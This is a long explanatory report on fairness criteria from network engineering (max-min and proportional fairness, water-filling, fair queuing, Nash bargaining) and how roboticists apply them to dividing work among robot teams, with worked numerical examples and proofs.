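# Fairness criteria from network resource allocation and their use in teams of robots

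## What is being shared, and what makes an allocation fair?

In network engineering, fairness is a property of how a system divides a limited resource among several users. The usual example is link capacity. Several data flows, each a stream of packets from one sender to one receiver, share a cable that carries ten megabits a second. Together the flows could fill the cable several times over, so some rule has to set each flow's rate. Since the early 1980s, engineers have written such rules as mathematical conditions, precise enough for anyone to check whether a given division meets them.

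A version of this problem arises in robotics. Suppose a dispatching program splits a dozen parcels among four delivery robots. The split determines how far each robot drives, when it finishes and how much battery it uses. The program divides work rather than network capacity, but since about 2018 roboticists have used the network engineers' criteria to decide which splits are fair.

In this report, fairness means that each participant receives a fair share of a system's resources. Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024) call this fairness "in the network engineering sense" in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where they train simulated vehicles to divide a set of destinations. Elsewhere in machine learning, fairness mostly means the absence of social bias, for example that a program screening loan applicants doesn't treat people differently by race or sex. Fairness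 in the network sense depends only on participants' shares, so they don't need to belong to any group.

### Allocations, feasible sets and efficiency

An allocation is a list of numbers showing how much each participant gets. When the number measures a burden, such as kilometres driven, it is called a cost, and less is better. A utility is a number, assigned by the designer, that measures how much a participant benefits from its share. It can be the share itself or some function of it. Engineers often choose a function that rises more slowly as the share grows, because the first megabit usually matters more than the tenth.

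The feasible set contains every allocation that the system can achieve. Radunović and Le Boudec (2006), in *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications*, draw one for two flows with a common destination. Flow 1 has its own link with capacity 7, flow 2 has its own link with capacity 3, and both then cross a shared link with capacity 8. If x₁ and x₂ are the two rates, the constraints are 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 7, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 8. Plotted with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the feasible set is a rectangle, 7 wide and 3 high, with its top right corner cut off.

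The allocation (3, 3) is feasible and perfectly equal, but it wastes capacity because flow 1 could rise to 5 while flow 2 stayed at 3. An allocation is Pareto efficient when any increase in one rate requires a decrease in another (Le Boudec, 2021, *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness*). The allocations (5, 3) and (7, 1) are both Pareto efficient, as is every point on the slanted edge between them. Efficiency rules out the wasteful allocations but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones to choose, so a fairness criterion has to make that choice. Max-min fairness, which gives priority to the smallest shares, selects (5, 3).

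A similar example with costs involves two robots, where each robot's cost is the distance it drives. Suppose two parcels must go to addresses that are each 3 km from the depot and 2 km from each other. One robot can deliver both and drive 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 km while the other stays parked, or each can deliver one and drive 6 km. Ignoring detours, the feasible set is (8, 0), (0, 8) and (6, 6), with nothing in between because a parcel can't be split. All three allocations are Pareto efficient, since switching from any one to another makes at least one robot drive farther.

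### Why not take the highest total?

The obvious way to choose among efficient allocations is to pick the one with the largest total. For the two flows above, this rule doesn't narrow the choice, because every point on the slanted edge adds up to 8. In other networks, the allocation with the largest total can be very unfair to some flows.

Le Boudec's example has two links in a row, each with a capacity of 10 Mb/s. One long flow crosses both links, one short flow crosses only the first, and nine short flows cross only the second. If the long flow gets x₀ Mb/s and the short flows use the rest, the short flow on the first link gets 10 − x₀ and the nine on the second share 10 − x₀. The total is x₀ + (10 − x₀) + (10 − x₀), or 20 − x₀. Each Mb/s for the long flow displaces 2 Mb/s of other traffic, so the total is highest when the long flow gets nothing.

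This can happen without a network. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) describes two jobs that compete for one machine, where one job brings a higher reward. A controller that maximises the summed reward may give that job all the machine time and leave the other waiting indefinitely. If job A earns 2 per hour of machine time and job B earns 1, giving A the whole hour earns 2. Splitting the hour equally, which is the proportionally fair choice here, earns 1 for A and 0.5 for B, a total of 1.5. Max-min fairness gives A a third of the hour and B two thirds, so that each earns about 0.67, and the total falls to 1.33. Maximising the sum starves job B because the sum measures only the total reward, not how it is divided, so the participant that earns the most reward per unit of the resource gets all of it. Minimising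 total cost has the same effect in the two-robot example, where the plan with the shortest total distance, 8 km against 12, gives one robot all the work.

Sharing a network equally can mean giving every flow the same rate or the same amount of capacity, and either can be defended as equal treatment. *Data Networks*, the standard textbook by Bertsekas and Gallager, illustrates the difference with a network of n links in a row, each with a capacity of 1. One session (the book's term for a flow) crosses all n links, and each link also carries one short session of its own. With three links, shutting off the long session gives the highest total rate, 3. Equal rates give every session ½, for a total of 2, but the long session then uses ½ on each of three links, three times the capacity that a short one uses. Equal use of capacity gives the long session ¼ and each short one ¾, for a total of 2.5.

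Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, separate choosing the quantity to equalise from measuring how equal it is. The choice must come first, and they leave it to the application. They list response time, throughput, throughput multiplied by the number of links crossed, and the fraction of each user's demand that the system meets as candidates. For robots, the candidates include distance, time and energy, and a plan that equalises one of them can leave another very uneven.

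### Objectives and scores

Engineers use two kinds of fairness criteria, objectives and scores. An objective is a function that a planner maximises or minimises over the feasible set to choose an allocation. A score is a number that grades an existing allocation. Max-min and proportional fairness use objectives. Jain's index is a score calculated from a list of shares, and it reaches 1 when all the shares are equal.

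Confusing the two can waste capacity. In the two-flow network, Jain's index is 1 for the allocation (3, 3) and 64/68, about 0.94, for (5, 3). A planner that maximised the index would hold flow 1 at 3, leaving two units of capacity idle with no benefit to flow 2. The index depends only on the allocation itself, not on which other allocations were feasible.

*FairFly* (Kurtz and Abbas, 2020) plans flights for drones that share city airspace. Each drone has a range of possible flight durations, and the simplest fairness function is highest when every drone's duration falls at the same fraction of its range. In simulations with 5 to 20 quadrotors, the planner reached perfect fairness by this measure by giving every drone the longest flight its mission allowed. A second version of the function sensibly adds a penalty for long flights, but the result then depends on how heavily the designer weights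 the penalty.

A score does no such harm when it is used only for evaluation. *Priority-Aware Multi-Robot Coverage Path Planning* (2026) presents a planner for robots that sweep an area together, and measures balance as the longest path divided by the average path. With 5 robots, the ratio is 1.01 for both this planner and an older one. With 20 robots, it rises to 1.27 for the new planner and 1.21 for the older one. Balance therefore worsens under both planners as the team grows, but the ratio does not show whether a better-balanced plan existed. Aloor and colleagues use one measure, the average distance travelled divided by its spread across the team, both as a reward during training and to evaluate the results. They assign destinations using a different objective, which limits the longest distance.

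### How the criteria arose

The earliest definitions classed an allocation as either fair or unfair. According to Jain, Chiu and Hawe, Bharath-Kumar and Jaffe held in 1981 that an algorithm was unfair if it left any user with zero throughput and fair otherwise, even if some users got only one bit per hour. Jaffe's own stricter version required each user's throughput to be at least as large as that of every other user with the same bottleneck. Bertsekas and Gallager gave the idea its textbook form, max-min flow control, which makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In 1984, Jain, Chiu and Hawe, then at Digital Equipment Corporation, measured fairness by degree instead. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Kelly introduced proportional fairness, which weighs percentage gains against percentage losses; the University of Cambridge's *Proportional Fairness*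 page lists the founding paper under 1997 and a longer treatment with Maulloo and Tan under 1998. Mo and Walrand's *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control* (2000) then combined max-min and proportional fairness in one family with an adjustable parameter, alpha. They considered it controversial which allocation was fair when one connection used more links than the others, and alpha lets a designer choose a position between the two criteria.

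Much of this had precedents in economics, where the rule of maximising the position of the worst-off person is named after the philosopher John Rawls. Radunović and Le Boudec make this connection explicit. They also show that whether a max-min fair allocation exists, and which one it is, depends only on the feasible set. Max-min fairness can therefore be applied outside networks, for example to a set that describes trips.

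Roboticists had meanwhile developed similar ideas independently. Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues (2005), in *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing*, had robots bid for the places to visit and proved guarantees for several team objectives. Two common objectives in such routing problems are to minimize the sum of path costs and to minimize the maximum path cost, and the second is already close to a fairness criterion. Later work explicitly borrowed fairness criteria from networking. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Alpha-Fair Routing in Urban Air Mobility with Risk-Aware Constraints*, route air traffic so that the volumes serving different communities are alpha-fair, with Austin as the test case. *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (2026) restates the max-min and proportional fairness conditions almost symbol for symbol, replacing the rate of a flow with the welfare of a moving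 agent.

### Why want fairness among machines?

The reasons for sharing work evenly among robots concern the people who own the robots, wait for them or compete with them. A robot has no welfare, so sending it on the longer trip does not wrong it.

One reason to divide work evenly is wear. *Exploration and Coordination of Complementary Multi-Robot Teams* (2019) argues that balanced involvement in missions means equal wear and tear. It tests a team of four "hunters" and two "gatherers" over 100 missions and finds no statistically detectable difference in average effectiveness between robots of the same type. The paper treats this as proof of fairness, but failing to detect a difference does not establish equality. Averages over many missions are at least the right thing to examine, because wear accumulates and an imbalance in one mission can offset an imbalance in another. *Phase-Adaptive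 LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation* (2025) also aims for even wear. In one mode, its allocator gives workload fairness 70% of the weight and task success 30%, and it accepts success rates 10–20% lower in return for even wear and less dependence on any single robot. That is a large sacrifice for longevity, and it would make sense only where replacing a robot is expensive or a breakdown stops the whole site.

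Battery charge is a more urgent concern than bearing wear, because a flat battery can end a mission the same day. Radunović and Le Boudec study networks of battery-powered sensors that relay one another's data, where the routing determines how long each sensor lasts. If one relay carries most of the traffic, it runs out of power first. *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026) makes the general point that, in routing, traffic control and cloud computing, fair allocation protects the system from interruptions that can leave particular agents depleted or cut off from a service.

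A team's owner may also simply want the job finished quickly. The makespan, the time at which the last robot finishes, depends on the most heavily loaded robot, so shifting work away from that robot can let the team finish earlier. *A segment anchoring-based balancing algorithm for agricultural multi-robot task allocation* (2025) does this for farm robots that must stop to recharge. Its balancing step pools the tasks that come after each robot's final charging stop, then replans and redistributes them to narrow the gaps in working time. Fairness is only a partial by-product of reducing the makespan. Finishing times of 5, 5 and 10 hours have the same makespan as 9, 9 and 10, so an owner who cares only about makespan has no reason to prefer the more equal allocation.

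The case for fairness is strongest when the robots belong to different owners, which is also the case most like a network. Kurtz and Abbas imagine two drones that both meet a ten-minute deadline, one by a one-minute path and the other by a nine-minute path, although a more balanced plan exists. The operator with the short path can send its drone out again sooner and wastes less energy in holding patterns. Kurtz and Abbas expect smaller operators to stay away from an airspace that has no explicit rule against such outcomes. In *FiReFly*, Fronda, Hoxha and Abbas (2025) consider energy instead of time. A planner that aims only at safety and mission success may bring a few robots home quickly while others loiter, which raises some operators' costs and could leave a passenger-carrying vehicle with a dangerously low battery. They divide each robot's energy by its solo cost, the energy it would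 use with the airspace to itself, because a long mission needs more energy than a short one whatever the other drones do.

They also observe that a plan with low total energy use can still be unfair to some of the robots, and that a plan with high total energy use can be fair. This may matter little to a single owner, because savings on one robot offset the extra expense of another. Rival companies don't share savings, so a plan that reduces total energy use by sending one company's drones on a longer route raises that company's costs while the others benefit.

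## What does max-min fairness require, and how is it computed?

Operators who compete for the same airspace or cable won't accept an allocation just because its total is good. Any of them can object if its own share could grow at the expense of someone who has more. A max-min fair allocation rules out this objection, because no share can rise without lowering another that is equal or smaller.

A feasible allocation x is max-min fair if, for every feasible allocation y that gives some participant s more than x does (yₛ > xₛ), some participant t gets less in y and had no more than s in x (yₜ < xₜ ≤ xₛ). In the two-flow network of the previous section, (5, 3) is max-min fair. Flow 2 already fills its own link, so it can't rise. Flow 1 could rise to 5.5 only if flow 2 fell to 2.5, and flow 2 has the smaller rate. The allocation (7, 1) is not max-min fair, because flow 2 could rise from 1 to 2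 and only flow 1, which has 7, would get less.

A feasible set has at most one max-min fair allocation. Le Boudec proves this by supposing there are two, x and y. Among the participants who get more in y than in x, let i be the one with the smallest share in x. Since x is fair and i gets more in y, some participant j whose share in x is no larger than i's must get less in y, so yⱼ < xⱼ ≤ xᵢ. Since y is also fair and j gets more in x, some participant k whose share in y is no larger than j's must get less in x, so xₖ < yₖ ≤ yⱼ. Then k also gets more in y than in x, and its share in x is smaller than i's, which contradicts the choice of i.

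### Why the largest minimum is not enough

Max-min fairness requires more than making the smallest share as large as possible, although its name suggests only that. In the two-flow network the smallest share can't exceed 3, so the simpler rule ranks (5, 3) and the wasteful (3, 3) equally. Radunović and Le Boudec find the same weakness in the Rawlsian rule from economics, whose optimum need not be Pareto efficient.

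Giving every flow the same rate can waste much of a link's capacity. In Le Boudec's network of two 10 Mb/s links, ten of the eleven flows cross the second link, so the largest possible minimum rate is 1 Mb/s. If every flow gets 1 Mb/s, the first link, which carries only the long flow and one short flow, wastes 8 Mb/s. The max-min fair allocation raises that short flow to 9 Mb/s. This doesn't reduce any other flow's rate, because the long flow can't use the spare capacity while its other link is full.

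Leximin closes this gap by comparing more than the smallest share. It sorts the shares in each allocation from smallest to largest and compares the two lists in order. At the first position where they differ, the allocation with the larger share is better. For example, (5, 3) and (4, 3) sort to (3, 5) and (3, 4). They tie at 3, and 5 is larger than 4, so (5, 3) is better. An allocation is leximin optimal if no feasible allocation is better under this comparison.

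If a max-min fair allocation exists, it is also the only leximin optimum. But a leximin optimum need not be max-min fair, as Radunović and Le Boudec show with two artificial feasible sets. In one, the relevant points are (3, 1) and (1, 2). The leximin optimum is (3, 1), because (1, 3) beats (1, 2) once both are sorted. It is not max-min fair, since participant 2 could go from 1 to 2 at the expense of participant 1 alone, who has 3. The conditions disagree because max-min fairness depends on what the loser had before the change, while leximin also depends on how far the loser falls. Here participant 1 would fall to 1 and become the worst off. In the other set, (1, 3) and (3, 1) tie as leximin optima and neither is max-min fair.

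### Bottlenecks and water-filling

In a wired network where each flow follows a fixed route, an engineer can check max-min fairness one flow at a time. A link is a bottleneck for a flow if the link is full and no other flow on it has a higher rate. An allocation is max-min fair if and only if every flow has a bottleneck.

If every flow has a bottleneck, the allocation is max-min fair, because raising any flow means slowing another flow on its full bottleneck link, where no flow is faster than the one that gains. If some flow has no bottleneck, every full link on its route carries a faster flow. It can then gain a little by taking capacity from those faster flows and using spare capacity on the links that aren't full, so the allocation is not max-min fair.

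Water-filling, also called progressive filling, builds an allocation in which every flow has a bottleneck. It starts with all rates at zero and raises them at the same pace. When a link fills, the rates of the flows that cross it stop rising, and the other rates keep rising until another link fills.

In the two-flow network, while both flows have the same rate t, their own links require t ≤ 7 for flow 1 and t ≤ 3 for flow 2, and the shared link requires 2t ≤ 8. The tightest limit is t ≤ 3, so flow 2 stops at 3, when its own link fills. Flow 1 keeps rising. Its own link allows 7, but the shared link has only 8 − 3 = 5 left, so flow 1 stops at 5. The max-min fair allocation is (5, 3). Flow 2's bottleneck is its own link, and flow 1's is the shared link, which is full and where flow 1 has the higher rate.

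Le Boudec's network also takes two rounds. With every flow at rate t, the first link carries 2t and the second carries 10t, so the second fills at t = 1 and stops the long flow and the nine short ones. The remaining short flow then rises to 9. The method always works because when a link fills, every other flow on it has stopped at that moment or earlier, so a flow that stops then is at least as fast as the rest. Each round stops at least one flow, so there are never more rounds than flows.

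### Which feasible sets have a max-min fair allocation?

Radunović and Le Boudec prove that a max-min fair allocation exists whenever the feasible set is convex and compact. Their proof doesn't rely on bottlenecks, so it also covers problems without links. The set is convex if any weighted average of two feasible allocations is also feasible, and compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary.

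The proof starts from a leximin optimum x, which every compact set has. Suppose x fails the max-min test because some feasible y gives participant s more without taking anything from those who have xₛ or less. Because the feasible set is convex, mixing x with a small amount of y gives another feasible allocation. In this mixture, s has more than before, and nobody who had xₛ or less has lost anything. Anyone who has lost something started above xₛ and is still above it if the amount of y is small enough. The mixture is therefore better than x in leximin order, which contradicts the optimality of x.

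The artificial set with (3, 1) and (1, 2) shows why convexity matters. Their midpoint, (2, 1.5), beats both in leximin order, but the set doesn't contain it. A network can easily achieve such a mixture by running each allocation half the time. When a team divides whole parcels, its feasible set consists of separate points, so the theorem doesn't cover it and a max-min fair allocation may not exist.

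### Max-min Programming

No continuous function of the shares ranks allocations in leximin order, so a planner can't find the max-min fair allocation by maximising a single formula. Radunović and Le Boudec's general method, Max-min Programming, solves one optimisation per step. The first step finds the largest T such that some feasible allocation gives every participant at least T. The method then fixes the shares of the participants who can't get more than T at exactly T and repeats the optimisation for everyone else. It finishes in at most as many steps as there are participants.

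On the two-flow network, the first step yields T = 3. When both flows get at least 3, flow 2 must get exactly 3, while flow 1 can get anywhere from 3 to 5. Flow 2 therefore stays at 3, and the second step yields T = 5 for flow 1.

Max-min Programming finds the max-min fair allocation on any compact set that has one. On a set without one, it can return a bad allocation with no warning. For both of the artificial sets, it returns (1, 1), which isn't even Pareto efficient. Radunović and Le Boudec advise first checking that a max-min fair allocation exists, which only needs to be done once for each type of problem.

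Water-filling differs from Max-min Programming only in that it holds every rising share at exactly T, while Max-min Programming requires each to be at least T. This difference doesn't affect the result when the feasible set has the free-disposal property, meaning that any participant's share can be reduced, down to some fixed lower bound, and the allocation stays feasible. Network rates have this property because a flow can always send less. If an allocation gives every rising share at least T, free disposal allows the larger ones to be lowered to T, so both methods find the same T at every step.

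Water-filling also works with nonzero lower bounds. If the network guarantees flow 1 a rate of 0.5 and flow 2 a rate of 1, water-filling starts at (0.5, 1), raises flow 1 to 1, and then continues as before to (5, 3). Free disposal often fails when participants share a duty, because work that one robot gives up has to go to another. Water-filling can then fail at its first step, so min-max fairness, the equivalent condition for costs, often needs the general method.

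Water-filling is much faster where both methods work. With n participants and m linear constraints, it takes on the order of n × m operations, since each round only has to find which constraint fills first. Max-min Programming runs for up to n rounds and solves a linear program (an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints) in each. Linear programs can take exponential time in the worst case, but most practical ones take polynomial time.

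Water-filling needs constraints on the shares themselves, and these may not be given explicitly. In one of Radunović and Le Boudec's examples, every link has capacity 1. Source 1 sends to its destination over a direct link and through a relay, while source 2 sends only through the relay, and the two relayed paths share the relay's outgoing link. If all three paths are filled at the same pace, the relayed paths stop at ½ and the direct path continues to 1, so source 1 gets 1.5 and source 2 gets 0.5. This is max-min fair among paths but not among sources. In terms of the sources' total rates, the constraints are x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. Water-filling on those gives the allocation that is max-min fair among sources, (1, 1), in which source 1 uses only its direct link and leaves the relay to source 2.

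### Weights and several resources

Max-min fairness, as defined so far, treats all participants as having equal claims. In weighted max-min fairness, the designer gives each participant i a positive weight wᵢ and applies the same test to xᵢ/wᵢ instead of xᵢ. If two flows with weights 1 and 2 share one link of capacity c, they get c/3 and 2c/3, as Radunović and Le Boudec calculate. Water-filling still works if each rate rises at a speed proportional to its weight. In the two-flow network, if flow 1 has weight 3 and flow 2 has weight 1, the shared link fills when their rates reach 6 and 2.

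Weights are a special case of measuring each share through an increasing function. The function affects the allocation only if it differs between participants. Radunović and Le Boudec give both flows the utility x² and find fair utilities of 25 and 9, which again means rates of 5 and 3. The max-min test depends only on which values are larger or smaller, and applying the same increasing function to everybody doesn't change that. This helps a designer who can tell which of two robots is better off but not by how much.

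A weight can express how strong a claim is, but it doesn't help when participants need several resources in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) addresses this problem for computing clusters. A job's dominant resource is the one for which it uses the largest fraction of the cluster's supply, and that fraction is its dominant share. The rule applies max-min fairness to the dominant shares. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 9 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 2 GB, and each of user B's needs 2 processors and 1 GB. If each user runs three tasks, they use the whole cluster and both have a dominant share of two thirds. If each user had half the cluster instead, each could run only two whole tasks. Ghodsi and colleagues show that no user would do better with an equal split of every resource, and that users can't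 increase their allocation by lying about their requirements. Schedulers for computer clusters use the rule in practice. For example, Kube-Batch's design note *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* describes scheduling the next task from whichever job has the smallest dominant share.

### Fair queuing

Water-filling is a centralised calculation that needs every link capacity and every route. Routers can come close to the same result with a local rule called fair queuing. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989), in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*, designed it as an alternative to serving packets in order of arrival, which lets a single source take almost all of a link by sending fast enough. An earlier proposal by John Nagle kept a separate queue for each source and sent one packet from each in turn, so a source that flooded the router only lengthened its own queue. Nagle's version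 still favoured sources with long packets, because each turn sent one packet regardless of its length.

Ideally, a router would send one bit from each queue in each round, but no real router can do this. Demers and colleagues instead calculate the round in which each packet would finish under that ideal, and the router always sends the waiting packet with the earliest finish. A packet of P bits that starts in round S finishes in round S + P, where S is the round in which the packet arrives or the round in which the sender's previous packet finishes, whichever is later. Suppose source A has a queue of 1,000-bit packets and source B a queue of 500-bit packets, all of which arrived in round 0. A's first two packets finish in rounds 1,000 and 2,000, and B's first four in rounds 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000. The router therefore sends two of B's packets for each of A's, and the two sources get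 equal bandwidth. At any moment, the number of bits a source has sent differs from the ideal by at most one packet of the maximum size.

On a single link, the max-min fair allocation gives each user either its full request or a common fair share, whichever is smaller. If users request 2, 5 and 6 Mb/s on a 10 Mb/s link, they get 2, 4 and 4 Mb/s.

Fair queuing alone doesn't guarantee max-min fairness across several links. Le Boudec gives an example in which eleven sources share an 11 Mb/s link. Ten of them then continue over a 1 Mb/s link, and the other continues alone over a 10 Mb/s link. Fair queuing gives each source 1 Mb/s on the shared link. The ten sources then lose 90% of their packets at the slow link and end up with 0.1 Mb/s each, which wastes 9 Mb/s of the shared link. The remaining source gets 1 Mb/s, although its max-min fair rate is 10 Mb/s. A sliding window fixes this by limiting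 how much unacknowledged data each source may have in transit. The ten sources then slow down to the rate at which their packets arrive at their destinations, and the other source can use the freed capacity.

Demers and colleagues also had to decide what counts as a user. Counting each source as one user would give too little bandwidth to file servers, which serve many people at once. Counting each program on a computer would let people get more bandwidth by starting more programs. They chose pairs of source and destination as the best compromise, but acknowledged that a malicious source could still take more than its share by sending packets to many destinations. Similarly, if fair airspace rules counted every drone as one participant, an operator could claim more of the sky by registering more drones.

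### When one participant holds everyone down

The main objection to max-min fairness is that one badly placed participant can reduce everyone else's share to its own level. Wi-Fi is the standard example. Researchers found that when one distant station transmits at 1 Mb/s and the others at 11 Mb/s, every station gets a throughput of about 1 Mb/s. With one slow and one fast station, equal throughput means that the slow one occupies the channel for eleven twelfths of the time, and each gets about 0.92 Mb/s. Robots that share a charging dock would face the same problem. If one robot in a team of five has an old battery that charges at a tenth of the normal speed, giving every robot the same charge means that this robot occupies the dock for about 70% of the time.

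Radunović and Le Boudec (2004), in *Rate Performance Objectives of Multihop Wireless Networks*, prove that the problem extends beyond Wi-Fi. In their model of a wireless network, when batteries last long enough, the max-min fair allocation gives every flow the same rate, whatever the layout, the routes or the limits on transmission power. The cause is a property they call solidarity, which means that any flow's rate can rise a little if another's falls. Wired networks usually lack it. In the two-flow network, flow 2 can't exceed 3 however much flow 1 slows down, so flow 1 can rise to 5. In a wireless network, slowing a fast flow nearly always lets the slowest one speed up, so max-min fairness requires lowering the faster rates until all are equal.

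A companion paper by the same pair, *Why Max-min Fairness Is Not Suitable For Multi-Hop Wireless Networks*, demonstrates this with eight nodes in a ring, each sending to its neighbour, and a central node sending to a receiver outside the ring. As the receiver moves away, all nine max-min fair rates fall towards zero. Under proportional fairness, only the distant flow's rate falls towards zero, while the rates on the ring stay at the same order of magnitude.

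One reply is to set each Wi-Fi station's weight to its transmission speed, so that weighted max-min fairness equalises time on the channel instead of data. The slow station then gets half the time and 0.5 Mb/s, and the fast one gets 5.5 Mb/s. Tan and Guttag (2004), in *Time-based Fairness Improves Performance in Multi-Rate WLANs*, built a regulator that does this at the access point. They point out that no station gets worse access to the channel than it would if all stations had its speed. The slow station, for example, would also get 0.5 Mb/s if its neighbour were just as slow. The Linux kernel now includes an implementation by Høiland-Jørgensen, Kazior and colleagues (2017), described in *Ending the Anomaly*.

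Weighting works only if the weights fall as fast as the participant's situation worsens. Radunović and Le Boudec also tried equalising rate multiplied by distance, which gives distant flows smaller weights. Every flow was still limited by the worst one, because a radio signal weakens faster than in proportion to distance. They regard equal time as an improvement but find it hard to extend to networks where transmitters adjust their power or rate, so they recommend proportional fairness instead.

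Weights that do fall fast enough give the badly placed participant less, which max-min fairness is meant to prevent. This may be acceptable for a laptop, since its owner can often move closer to the access point. But a drone operator whose depot lies at the edge of the shared airspace can't easily move, so such weights would cut its share for a reason outside its control.

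## What does proportional fairness require, and how does one formula connect it to max-min?

Proportional fairness also gives less to participants in bad positions, but nobody has to choose weights. It compares gains and losses as percentages. In the Wi-Fi network with one slow and one fast station, switching from equal throughput to equal time lowers the slow station's rate by 45% and raises the fast one's by 500%. Equal time is therefore better by this measure, and it is the proportionally fair allocation.

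Frank Kelly's condition makes this exact. A feasible allocation x, in which every share is positive, is proportionally fair if every other feasible allocation y satisfies

(y₁ − x₁)/x₁ + (y₂ − x₂)/x₂ + … + (yₙ − xₙ)/xₙ ≤ 0.

Each term is the percentage change in one participant's share in a move from x to y. The condition requires that, for every move, the percentage gains add up to no more than the percentage losses.

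A network with three flows shows how proportional fairness differs from max-min fairness. Two links in a row each have capacity 1. A long flow crosses both links, and each link also carries one short flow. Max-min fairness gives all three flows ½, while proportional fairness gives the long flow ⅓ and each short flow ⅔. Moving from the max-min allocation to the proportionally fair one cuts the long flow's rate by 33% and raises each short flow's rate by 33%. These changes sum to +33%, so the max-min allocation fails the test. The reverse move raises the long flow's rate by 50% and cuts each short flow's rate by 25%. These changes sum to zero, which the condition allows, so the proportionally fair allocation passes.

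### From percentages to a product

Over a convex feasible set, the proportionally fair allocation is the one with the largest sum of logarithms, log x₁ + log x₂ + … + log xₙ. A planner can find it by maximizing this sum instead of testing an allocation against every alternative, which is impossible because there are infinitely many.

To see why, suppose x has the largest sum of logarithms and y is any other feasible allocation. Because the feasible set is convex, moving a small fraction ε of the way from x to y gives another feasible allocation. Participant i's share changes by ε(yᵢ − xᵢ), and the slope of the logarithm at xᵢ is 1/xᵢ, so log xᵢ changes by about ε(yᵢ − xᵢ)/xᵢ. If the percentage changes from x to y added up to more than zero, a small enough step would raise the sum of logarithms, which contradicts the choice of x. Conversely, suppose x passes Kelly's test. The logarithm's curve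 never rises above its tangent, so log yᵢ − log xᵢ is at most (yᵢ − xᵢ)/xᵢ. These bounds add up to zero or less, so no feasible y has a larger sum of logarithms.

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the proportionally fair allocation also maximises x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ, the Nash product. In the three-flow network, this product is 0.148 for the proportionally fair allocation and 0.125 for the max-min one. The product is zero if anyone gets nothing, so proportional fairness gives everyone a positive share whenever some feasible allocation does.

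Only the first half of the argument uses convexity, but convexity matters a good deal for robots. Suppose a team has only two plans, with utilities (2, 2) and (1, 3.5). The first has the larger product, 4 against 3.5. But switching to the second lowers one robot's utility by 50% and raises the other's by 75%, so the first plan fails Kelly's test. The second also fails, because switching back raises one robot's utility by 100% and lowers the other's by 43%. A planner can still maximise the product over these two plans, but neither is proportionally fair.

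The product rule also has an advantage over max-min fairness when participants measure their utilities in different units. If one operator counts parcels and another counts passengers, max-min fairness requires an exchange rate to determine who is worse off. The product rule does not, because rescaling one operator's numbers multiplies the product by the same constant for every allocation, which leaves the choice unchanged. The product rule does require a meaningful zero, because adding 10 to every utility can change which allocation has the largest product, although it does not change the max-min choice.

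### Nash's bargaining problem

Economists already had this product. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should agree on when they can cooperate in several ways and neither can affect the other without consent. He set both utilities to zero for the outcome without cooperation and assumed that the set of possible utility pairs was convex and compact. The scale of each person's utility is arbitrary in his theory, so it can't affect the bargain. He then imposed three conditions:

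- No other available bargain is better for both people.
- If the set of bargains is symmetric, both people gain equally.
- If the two would choose a bargain from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

Only the bargain with the largest product of utilities meets all of these conditions. Nash's proof rescales the utilities so that this bargain becomes (1, 1). No available pair can then add up to more than 2, because mixing such a pair with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. The set of available pairs therefore fits inside a symmetric square with one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. The first two conditions select (1, 1) from the square. The smaller set also contains (1, 1), so the third condition selects (1, 1) from that set too.

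In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter small goods. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. Their total would be higher, 18 instead of 17, but their product would be lower, 56 instead of 60. Handing over the ball lowers Bill's gain by 14% and raises Jack's by 25%.

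Proportional fairness extends Nash's bargaining solution to any number of participants, assuming each would get nothing without an agreement. This assumption suits data flows, since a flow with no share of the link sends nothing, but it may not suit companies. Suppose two drone operators divide one unit of airspace capacity, and the first could secure 0.4 without an agreement. Nash's solution splits the remaining 0.6 evenly, giving them 0.7 and 0.3. Proportional fairness doesn't account for the first operator's 0.4 and gives each 0.5, so the first operator would have a reason to object.

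Nash's third condition is the most disputed. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it and derived a different unique solution, which gives each person the same fraction of the most they could get. In the two-flow network from the earlier sections, flow 1 could get at most 7 and flow 2 at most 3, so their rule gives each flow 80% of its maximum, (5.6, 2.4). Nash's rule gives (5, 3), the max-min allocation. If flow 1's own link shrank from 7 to 5, Nash's allocation would not change, even though flow 1 had lost some of its options, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's would change to (5, 3). The dispute is over whether an option that a participant doesn't use should increase its share.

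### How prices lead flows to the fair allocation

Maximising the product directly requires a central planner that knows every route and capacity. In *Rate control in communication networks* (1998), Kelly, Maulloo and Tan showed that a network can reach the same allocation without one. Each link sets a price per unit of flow, which rises with the link's load. The price need not involve money, since a link can convey it by marking or dropping a fraction of the packets that cross it. Each flow receives only the total price along its own route.

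Kelly (2003), in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, gives the rule by which a flow adjusts its rate:

dx/dt = κ(w − xλ).

Here x is the flow's rate, λ is the sum of the prices on its links, w is its budget per unit of time, and κ sets how fast the flow reacts. The flow raises its rate when its charge, xλ, is below its budget and lowers it when the charge is above, so the rate settles at x = w/λ.

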